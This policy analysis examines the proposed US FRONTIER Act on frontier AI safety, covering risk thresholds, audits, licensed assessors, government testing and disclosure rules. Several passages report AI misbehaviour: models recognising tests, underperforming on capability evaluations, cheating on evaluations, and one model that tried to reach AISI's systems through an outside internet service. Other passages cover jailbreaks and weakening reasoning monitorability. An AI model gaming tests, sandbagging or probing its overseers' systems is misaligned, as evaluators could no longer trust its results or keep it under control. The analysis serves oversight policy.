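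Under the European code, a developer may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or people get around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, it must reduce them before proceeding, and if necessary restrict the model, hold it back or withdraw it. The developer also gives regulators a written justification for its decision, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the biology model, one such condition might be that somebody publishes a reliable way to switch off its refusals.

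A developer must decide separately whether to use each model internally at all, and Section 4(a) requires its framework to explain how it makes that decision. The equivalent state clauses cover only extensive internal use, but both state laws elsewhere require developers to assess and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

These clauses have become more important as models have improved. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the UK government, set out its view in October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. A single assessment just before release would miss such risks. The European code therefore has developers run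 lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, such as particular stages of training.

Finally, the federal bill and the state laws require the developer to review its framework at least once a year, but the developer decides whether anything needs to change. European developers must review theirs sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. They must also assess separately whether they followed the framework and whether it is good enough for the models they expect to have over the next 12 months.

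### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The bill sets out how safe a model has to be in its definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", not in Section 4(a). A developer reaches an acceptable level when it has reduced the risk enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, licensed outside assessors would use this as the benchmark when examining very large developers. Those are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other large developers would need only an audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks.

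To illustrate the test, suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, such as one that kills 10,000 people, with each death counted as a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If customers pay $10 billion a year for the model, they presumably get at least that much value from it, so the benefits are at least 100 times the expected loss. With the same benefits, the model would fail the test only if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 10 or higher.

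Regulators of other dangerous technologies often limit the risk itself. Under Federal Aviation Administration guidance, a catastrophic failure of an airliner system should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That limit does not depend on how profitable the airline is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

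The table applies both approaches to three invented models, with an equally invented ceiling of a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year.

| Illustrative model | Yearly benefits | Yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster | Expected yearly loss | Benefit test | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Pass | Fail |
| Popular assistant with far greater risk | $10 billion | 1 in 5 | $20 billion | Fail | Fail |
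| Little-used research model | $1 million | 1 in 50,000 | $2 million | Fail | Pass |

The benefit test has three advantages over a strict ceiling. It could allow a model that might save more lives than it endangers, for example by speeding up the search for a vaccine or finding software flaws before criminals do, while a ceiling might keep that model off the market. It would also stop a company from taking even a small risk for almost no benefit, as with the research model in the table. And Congress would not have to choose a number that might soon prove wrong.

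Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for a similar reason. He argues that technical standards written into a statute today would become misguided or irrelevant as models change, and that expert assessors should make the technical judgments instead. This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests or safeguards, but it is less persuasive against a ceiling, because a ceiling limits how much danger a company may create and lets the company choose how to stay within the limit.

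One reason for a ceiling is that the company and its customers get most of the benefits of a popular model, while the victims of an engineered disease might never have used it. The benefit test adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large enough gain for customers can justify a serious danger to other people. It also allows more danger as a product becomes more popular. If the assistant's benefits grew tenfold, the acceptable expected loss would grow tenfold too.

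A second problem is that a developer could pass while ignoring cheap safeguards. Suppose the popular assistant's developer could halve the risk by spending $10 million a year. This would be worth doing because it would prevent an expected loss of $50 million a year. But the definition would not require it, because the model already passes.

Risks also add up across companies. If ten models each had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one disaster in ten years would be nearly 10%, even though each developer could pass the test every year. A ceiling on each model's risk would have the same weakness unless regulators lowered it as the number of models grew.

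The definition also does not specify what an assessor should compare a model with. A new model may be only slightly more useful than the one it replaces but much more dangerous. It passes easily if the assessor counts all of its benefits, but it may fail if the assessor counts only the improvement over the old model. The Commerce Department could specify the comparison in its rules for assessors, and that might be the most important part of those rules.

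Congress could combine the two approaches, as British regulators of hazardous industries do. These regulators normally refuse to accept a risk above a certain level, whatever the benefits. Below that level, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For frontier models, this would address both the unfairness to outsiders and the neglect of cheap safeguards. It would also require someone to estimate the risk.

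### How good are present safety frameworks?

The best-known rating of AI companies' safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. Seven independent experts graded nine companies for its Summer 2026 index. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first overall and led in five of the six areas. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reported that the industry as a whole nonetheless failed on "existential" threats.

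These grades depend on the experts' judgment and on what the institute chose to grade. For example, the panel criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", although the American definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful federal activity. A company can also rank above its competitors without its models being acceptably safe.

Leading companies have also quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to an outside review reported in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026). California now requires a large developer that weakens its published framework to publish its reasons, but the law does not require those reasons to be good.

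Tests show that safeguards differ widely between models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two models' safeguards held, while the other two each failed for under $300. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a newer tracker of how models behave as agents also found large differences, with open-weight models doing worst.

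The best safeguards have improved quickly. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get around every system's safeguards in some way.

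The wide gap between companies is a strong argument for minimum requirements. Alongside its results, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that some developers already use. Commerce could write a similar rule under the FRONTIER Act without requiring any new technology. Such a rule would most improve the weakest safeguards. It would not establish whether the strongest are good enough, a harder question that the benefit test is meant to address.

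### Can the tests be trusted?

Any judgment about risk depends on the tests behind it, and rare failures are hard to measure even in simple cases. Suppose a safeguard must fail no more than once in 10,000 dangerous requests. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets that standard. Those attempts would also have to resemble real attacks, and attackers keep inventing new methods.

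A further difficulty is that frontier models can often tell that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Developers therefore need to know how a model acts outside tests as well as in them. If a model has recognized a test, its good behavior there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The model would not necessarily behave badly outside the test, but the test cannot rule that out.

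Tests of ability can also mislead. A model that underperformed on a biology test could appear to be below a threshold it had crossed. The European code mentions this possibility in its definition of deception, and it requires developers to work to draw out a model's full abilities before measuring them.

A model can also score too high by cheating. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its ability tests but treats the monitor's results as a minimum, because it may miss some cases. A setup error made one of AISI's hacking tests impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the case shows that testing a dangerous model can create risks.

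Developers and testers partly make up for these weaknesses by reading the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, a person or a second AI system can stop it. This method is also becoming less reliable. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that finding, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

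This uncertainty affects the benefit test. If the evidence on the popular assistant fits any yearly chance of disaster between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, the expected loss from a $100 billion disaster would be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion a year. The model passes easily at the low end, but at the high end the expected loss equals all of its benefits. A company under pressure to release the model would have a reason to prefer the low estimate. A fixed ceiling would not solve the problem, because nobody could show that the model was below it.

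Lawmakers can still decide who bears the burden of uncertainty about a model's risks. The European code puts much of it on developers by requiring a safety margin, which must be wider when their evidence is poor. Section 4(a) requires no margin, but the Commerce official could add one to the minimum requirements. The code also requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with any reasoning text it produces. The reasoning text will help evaluators less if it reveals less of what the model is doing.

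## Who would check what developers say?

Most of what the public knows about a frontier model's dangers comes from the company that built it, so both honest mistakes and false claims could go unnoticed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" of policymakers, companies and advocates who want independent assessments.

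The FRONTIER Act would create two checks by private parties. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to review its compliance each year, and the very largest would also need an adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). OpenAI has proposed that government testers at CAISI examine the most capable models before release.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a biology test before every release and to hold back any model that crosses the threshold. The company might skip the test, or run it honestly but with a threshold that is far too high. The test might also miss an ability the model has. Each kind of check is good at finding a different failure.

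### The yearly compliance audit

A compliance audit should catch a skipped test. Under section 4(c) of the House text, the auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework, describe any material departures and explain the reasons for them. The auditor would also examine the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out. A lead auditor would have to sign the result.

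The developer must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published with redactions. But it may forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them from the building. These limits protect trade secrets and security, though they would also make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding the developer disputes.

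An auditor who finds that the company ran the biology test as promised would not have to say that the threshold was absurd. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to fail an audit than one that made precise and demanding promises. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks would reduce this problem, depending on how strict they were. A yearly audit might also examine a model many months after its public release.

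The bill is also unclear about what officials would see. One clause gives the Commerce official and the attorney general access to a redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports the bill but wants Congress to clarify "some of the auditing provisions", according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' reactions from Lori Trahan's office.

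### Assessment by a licensed organization

Section 5 would require an IVO to assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, applying the bill's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would cover the company's internal use of models as well as public releases.

To get a license, an organization would submit a plan to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the organization's tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary could approve the plan only after finding that the organization was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Two IVOs could use quite different methods. Fathom, an organization that promotes this model, sees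 that flexibility as the model's main advantage over a law that fixes one testing method, because competing IVOs could improve their methods as the science advances.

An IVO would have stronger rights of access than an auditor. The developer could impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so the government would learn if, for example, the developer refused to let the IVO test a version of the model without safeguards.

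The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, making it harder for the developer to bargain over the final version before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would fix any problems. The IVO would have another seven days to assess whether those fixes were adequate, and the developer would have to send that assessment to the Under Secretary.

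The IVO would have to file a supplemental report within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favorable finding. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then consider an emergency order.

For problems short of an emergency, the IVO's power is less certain. Section 5 sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for a developer that refuses access or fails to respond to a report, but it does not directly require the developer to make the recommended fixes. It leaves Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could refer to the developer's failings or the IVO's own. As drafted, a company could probably reply on time that it disagreed, publish a redacted report and not make the fixes. The Under Secretary would at least know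 about the dispute and could order another assessment.

An assessor with full access could still miss the hidden biology skill, because it would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as everyone else. It could also miss a problem the company had not written down. Employees might know where to look, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

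### Can a company's own assessor be independent?

Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits but are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One of the oldest is that an assessor who depends on a company for income has a reason to keep the company happy. Even an honest assessor may resolve doubtful cases in the client's favor, knowing that the client could hire someone else next year.

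Credit ratings offer unusually clear evidence. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers, and that Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match once it charged issuers too.

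Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and their plants reduced their pollution.

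In American financial auditing, companies still pay their own auditors, but federal law regulates the relationship. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to rotate, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. The board's inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but regulation hasn't solved the problem.

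The FRONTIER Act contains parts of these remedies. Section 4(c) bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's result. It is unclear whether a "financial interest" would include a large consulting contract like Andersen's. Developers would still choose their own IVOs, and the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs mostly to Commerce. Commerce must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts.

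The threat of losing a license is meant to push the other way. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if:

- its plan was materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- it lost its independence from the AI industry;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it broke its other duties under section 5;
- models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe.

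An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had identified the relevant problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was at fault for not making the fix. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems in writing, but it might also encourage long lists of minor warnings, written mainly to protect the IVO.

The threat would work only if somebody discovered that a favorable assessment was wrong. In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by measuring the same chimney. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax IVO might keep its license for years simply because nothing had gone wrong. The bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements is the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Using this power regularly, with a different IVO each time, would probably do more to encourage honesty than another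 disclosure form.

Under the bill, a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Some protection is reasonable, since few organizations would assess a model if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But the immunity would cover carelessness and even gross negligence, so the license rules matter much more.

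The small number of customers adds to the pressure. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If three IVOs shared five clients, most would depend on one or two companies for nearly all their income from this work. A large accounting firm can survive losing a difficult client, but an IVO might not. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection of assessors as standard remedies, but with so few qualified organizations, Commerce might have no replacement to rotate in.

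The bill may still change on these points. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Testing by the government

CAISI does not depend on developers for income and can examine a model directly instead of reading the company's account. It already has voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers.

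In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI could take control of the systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek for those tests, because anyone can download its models.

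CAISI's resources have been small. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024, while Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised a budget of about £66 million a year. Khan estimates that an earlier draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. With that budget, Khan expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts, whom AI companies pay far more, and building secure computers for classified work. Running the tests would be comparatively cheap.

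A government tester could use information that no private assessor would have. If intelligence agencies knew which step of weapons production a hostile group was stuck on, CAISI could test whether a model helped with that step. Khan warns that usable security clearances and arrangements for sharing such information do not yet exist, and that setting them up may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

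CAISI is independent of industry but not of politicians. Its leaders answer to the Commerce secretary, and the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. A private IVO would be somewhat more independent of politicians, though it would need a license from an official the Commerce secretary appoints.

Testing a model also reveals little about the company that made it. The table shows what each kind of check could be expected to find if the people doing it are competent and honest.

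| Problem | Compliance audit | IVO assessment | CAISI test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped a test it had promised | Yes | Yes | Only by chance |
| The danger threshold is too high | No | Yes | Partly, if the model proves dangerous |
| A new jailbreak defeats the safeguards | No | Perhaps, if the IVO attacks the model | Yes, if testers find it in time |
| Staff used an unreleased model without the promised controls | Yes | Yes | No |
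| The model helps with a secret weapons technique | No | Unlikely | Perhaps, with classified information |
| The model behaves well only when it detects a test | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

### OpenAI's blueprint

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed making CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine what each model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained, and could recommend changes.

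The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release a model, and would then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's proposal also includes yearly compliance audits and periodic assessments by organizations certified by CAISI. The assessments would cover what a pre-release test could miss, such as the security of a developer's models, its internal use of them and signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had gone through a recognized evaluation.

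Khan's main criticism is that a compulsory evaluation with no power to stop a release is close to advice. A company that disagreed with CAISI could still go ahead, though doing so would damage its reputation somewhat and might lead to lawsuits later. Khan thinks this arrangement is workable for most risks but weak for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo an engineered epidemic.

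The deadline makes this worse. If three companies finished new models in the same month and CAISI had staff to test only one before the deadline, the other two could go on sale untested. A company might even time a release for a busy period to avoid testing. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, or enough money to keep up.

OpenAI has reasons for both choices. A government that can veto a product can also delay it indefinitely or punish a company it dislikes, as many people suspected the administration of doing to Anthropic. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. A firm deadline also prevents officials from blocking a model by never finishing the test. But a deadline with a short extension would do that almost as well, and Congress could reserve the power to stop a release for extreme cases. According to Khan, Anthropic's proposal,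 published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

The blueprint also has CAISI develop some of its methods with the companies it would test, particularly those for measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development. Some cooperation is unavoidable, but Khan worries that whoever designs the measurement effectively decides what counts as dangerous. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, get outside experts to check them and keep the final say over their content.

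### Before a private market exists

The FRONTIER Act provides no substitute for IVOs while the market for them develops. A very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO once Commerce had licensed one with room for new clients. If Commerce took its full 180 days to write the rules and another six months to issue the first license, the duty would begin about two years after Congress passed the bill, and if no applicant qualified, it would never begin. The yearly compliance audits would start after a year, but they would not cover whether the safeguards were adequate.

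ARI argues that the government must supply independent assurance first, because a private market for it does not yet exist and will probably take time to develop. Under its proposal, officials could gradually hand the work to approved private organizations, but would always keep the authority to act if those organizations failed.

Khan questions whether a private market for assessments is needed. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine. But five developers with two regular reports each would need only ten assessments a year, which a government team might manage. Khan suggests that such a team could be quicker to set up than a new industry and would avoid having companies pay their own assessors. The workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, so Khan considers a mix of government and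 private assessors reasonable.

This seems the strongest argument against relying on IVOs from the start, but it depends on Congress paying for a much larger CAISI. A poorly funded government assessor would have no conflict of interest, but it would have too little time to look closely. Private organizations can offer higher salaries, and supporters of IVOs argue that competition would improve their methods. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent. Congress could use those reports to decide how much work to leave with the government.

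Massachusetts may create demand for outside testers sooner. On July 24, its Senate passed an economic development bill that would, among other things, make developers of the most capable models have them tested for catastrophic risk by independent evaluators. The House version has no such provision, and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree on a final text (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

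## What would developers have to disclose, and to whom?

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to publish a report on each new model. They would also have to give the Commerce Department the passages removed from the public report, a list of the company's owners and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Employees often know more than the public or the department, but the bill would not protect them from retaliation for speaking up.

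### The public report

Section 4(d) of the U.S. House of Representatives text would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must be machine-readable and cover:

- the release date, the supported languages and the kinds of output, such as text or images;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
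- what has changed, if the model is a modified version;
- each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, and its results;
- how far outsiders took part in assessing the model, and any other steps taken under the framework;
- a way for people to contact the developer.

The federal bill's list is almost the same as California's and New York's, but the bill would require the risk items from every frontier developer, while the states require them only from large ones. That may make little difference, because those items mostly concern work done under a safety framework, which only large developers would need to have.

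The EU's AI Act makes providers publish a summary of their training content, which the American frontier AI laws do not require. But a developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice sends its full safety report to the Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only as far as the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The federal bill would let a developer that released a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons send the report to the Commerce Department and delay publishing it until a wider release. Developers would not have to publish reports on models they never released outside the company.

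Section 4(e) would prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in a transparency report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them, so it could also apply to a company's remarks in an interview. Both rules excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

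### What the Commerce Department would receive

A developer that redacted a document before publishing it would have to send Commerce the full version. California and New York only require the developer to keep the removed text for five years, so their officials would have to ask for it and perhaps go to court to get it.

Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Commerce would have to agree to any other schedule, whereas California's SB 53 lets a developer choose another reasonable one. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made such assessments public, but the bill was amended to require confidential summaries instead, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

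For most developers, these summaries would be the government's only regular source of information about models the public has not seen. Commerce would get only the summaries, and section 4 gives it no power to demand the assessments behind them. With three months between summaries, a company could start using a powerful new model in January and first describe its risks to the government at the end of March.

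Under section 4(k), a large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would give the company's names, its offices and three contacts. A privately held company would also have to identify everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. Commerce would therefore learn if a foreign government's investment fund owned 10% of a private developer.

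A publicly traded company would have to name only owners of at least 50%, but securities law already makes investors disclose stakes above 5% in listed companies. Developers would renew their statements every year and pay a fee to cover the cost, and those that failed to file could face penalties of $10,000 a day. Commerce would publish a list of the developers that had filed, but the bill does not make clear whether the list would include their owners.

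These rules would put sensitive material from every leading developer in one department. The bill requires Commerce to restrict access to incident reports and quarterly summaries, but it doesn't mention the unredacted copies in that requirement. Section 5 exempts licensed assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but section 4 has no such exemption. Commerce could probably withhold most of the material as trade secrets or confidential business information, but an express exemption, like California's for quarterly summaries, would be safer.

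### When does a redaction protect the public?

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that its safeguards will block at least 99% of a set of dangerous biology requests, but in the final test they block 83%. The developer must report the result but wants to remove some details.

| Detail withheld | Use to an attacker | Loss to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the requests that got through | High, since an attacker could copy them | Very small |
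| Design of the filter that blocks requests | High, since it would help an attacker get around the filter | Some, though the score still shows how well it works |
| The 83% score | Low, since an attacker can try the model and find out | Large, since nobody can see that the developer missed its target |

The first two redactions protect the public, and the third mainly protects the company. The developer could still plausibly justify the third under Section 4(f), which allows redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms", because an attacker could infer from a score of 83% that about one request in six gets through.

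That argument would be harder to make under California's law, which does not list risk-prevention mechanisms as a ground for redaction. California also requires every redaction to be "necessary" for one of the purposes it does list, while Section 4(f) has no such requirement. Both provisions require the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, but a description such as "safeguard test results, withheld for security" might be enough.

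Commerce would see the 83% score in the unredacted copy. Section 4 has no procedure for challenging a redaction, so it is less clear what officials could do next. If the rest of the report implied that the safeguards had met their target, the developer might have knowingly conveyed a false impression, and the attorney general could sue. A developer that left the score out and made no claims about it would be harder to catch.

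Section 5 of the bill already contains a better rule for redactions in the public versions of assessors' reports on very large developers. The redactions must be "reasonably necessary", and federal officials or participating state attorneys general can ask for a review, which Commerce must finish within 30 days. Congress could apply the same rule to transparency reports, and could also require developers to always publish the threshold, the score and whether the model passed.

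### Employees who know more

Even the 83% might be misleading. Perhaps the testers first got 60%, dropped the hardest requests and ran the test again. Commerce's unredacted copy would still show 83%, and the company's own staff would be the most likely to know about the 60%.

Current and former employees of frontier companies have argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws do too little to protect them. As CSET recounts, those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve conduct that is still legal. Contracts can also keep people quiet. Under exit terms that OpenAI dropped in May 2024, former employees could have lost vested shares for criticizing the company.

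SB 53 deals with part of this problem by protecting employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

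The tester in the example would probably qualify for this protection. A salesperson who heard about the discarded result would not, but could rely on California's general labor law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, although companies often use outsiders to test their models. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

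Illinois has similar whistleblower protections, including notice of employees' rights and an anonymous channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). New York's legislators dropped such protections from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labor law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the omission matters less.

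The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to Commerce, but a manipulated test score would not normally count as one. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft prohibited retaliation against employees who reported violations of federal AI law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and Obernolte sponsored in the House, would cover reports of serious dangers as well as violations.

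Restoring the draft's section would be a fairly small change and would give Commerce a source of information that does not depend on the company's cooperation. CSET also proposes a secure line for employees to tell a body such as CAISI when their company is not keeping its stated commitments. It suggests that paying whistleblowers may be appropriate, because whistleblowing can damage their careers.

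### What companies published before the law required it

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, but the two are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition used rewritten indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

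IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one. Companies that had signed the European Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others.

The index covers much that the FRONTIER Act would not require companies to disclose, including training data and how people use the models, so a company could comply fully with the bill and still score badly. Companies did better on the subjects closest to section 4(d), and tended to publish their evaluations of capabilities and risks. Their main weakness was in explaining their methods. They often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped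 with the test material. Such overlap may make a model look more capable than it is, because the model has already seen the answers.

The index in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) included Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 shows how informative a voluntary report can be. In one trial, participants who planned how to acquire biological weapons using only the internet scored an average of 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. These scores show that the model made a large difference, without giving readers anything they could use to make a weapon.

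Other developers published late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. Section 4(d) would prohibit such delays, and California has prohibited them since January 2026. A company might argue that an "experimental" release does not count, because the bill excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. That argument would be hard to make for a product open to the general public.

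### Would the First Amendment allow it?

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak, but courts are more lenient when a law makes a business disclose facts about its products. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government may require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. That standard would easily cover a model's release date, but it might not cover a company's opinion on whether its model could help cause a catastrophe.

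Opponents can point to two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and other disputed categories. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a rule that would have required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to give those assessments to the state, not the public. Keeping the quarterly summaries confidential would therefore not be enough to protect them from a similar challenge.

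Both of those laws pushed companies to give opinions about lawful speech. A frontier developer would instead report how its own product performed in tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, measured against thresholds the developer had chosen. That looks much closer to a factual disclosure, so the reporting duties in section 4(d) would probably survive. A rule that made companies estimate the probability of a disaster would be more vulnerable, because the estimate would depend heavily on judgment.

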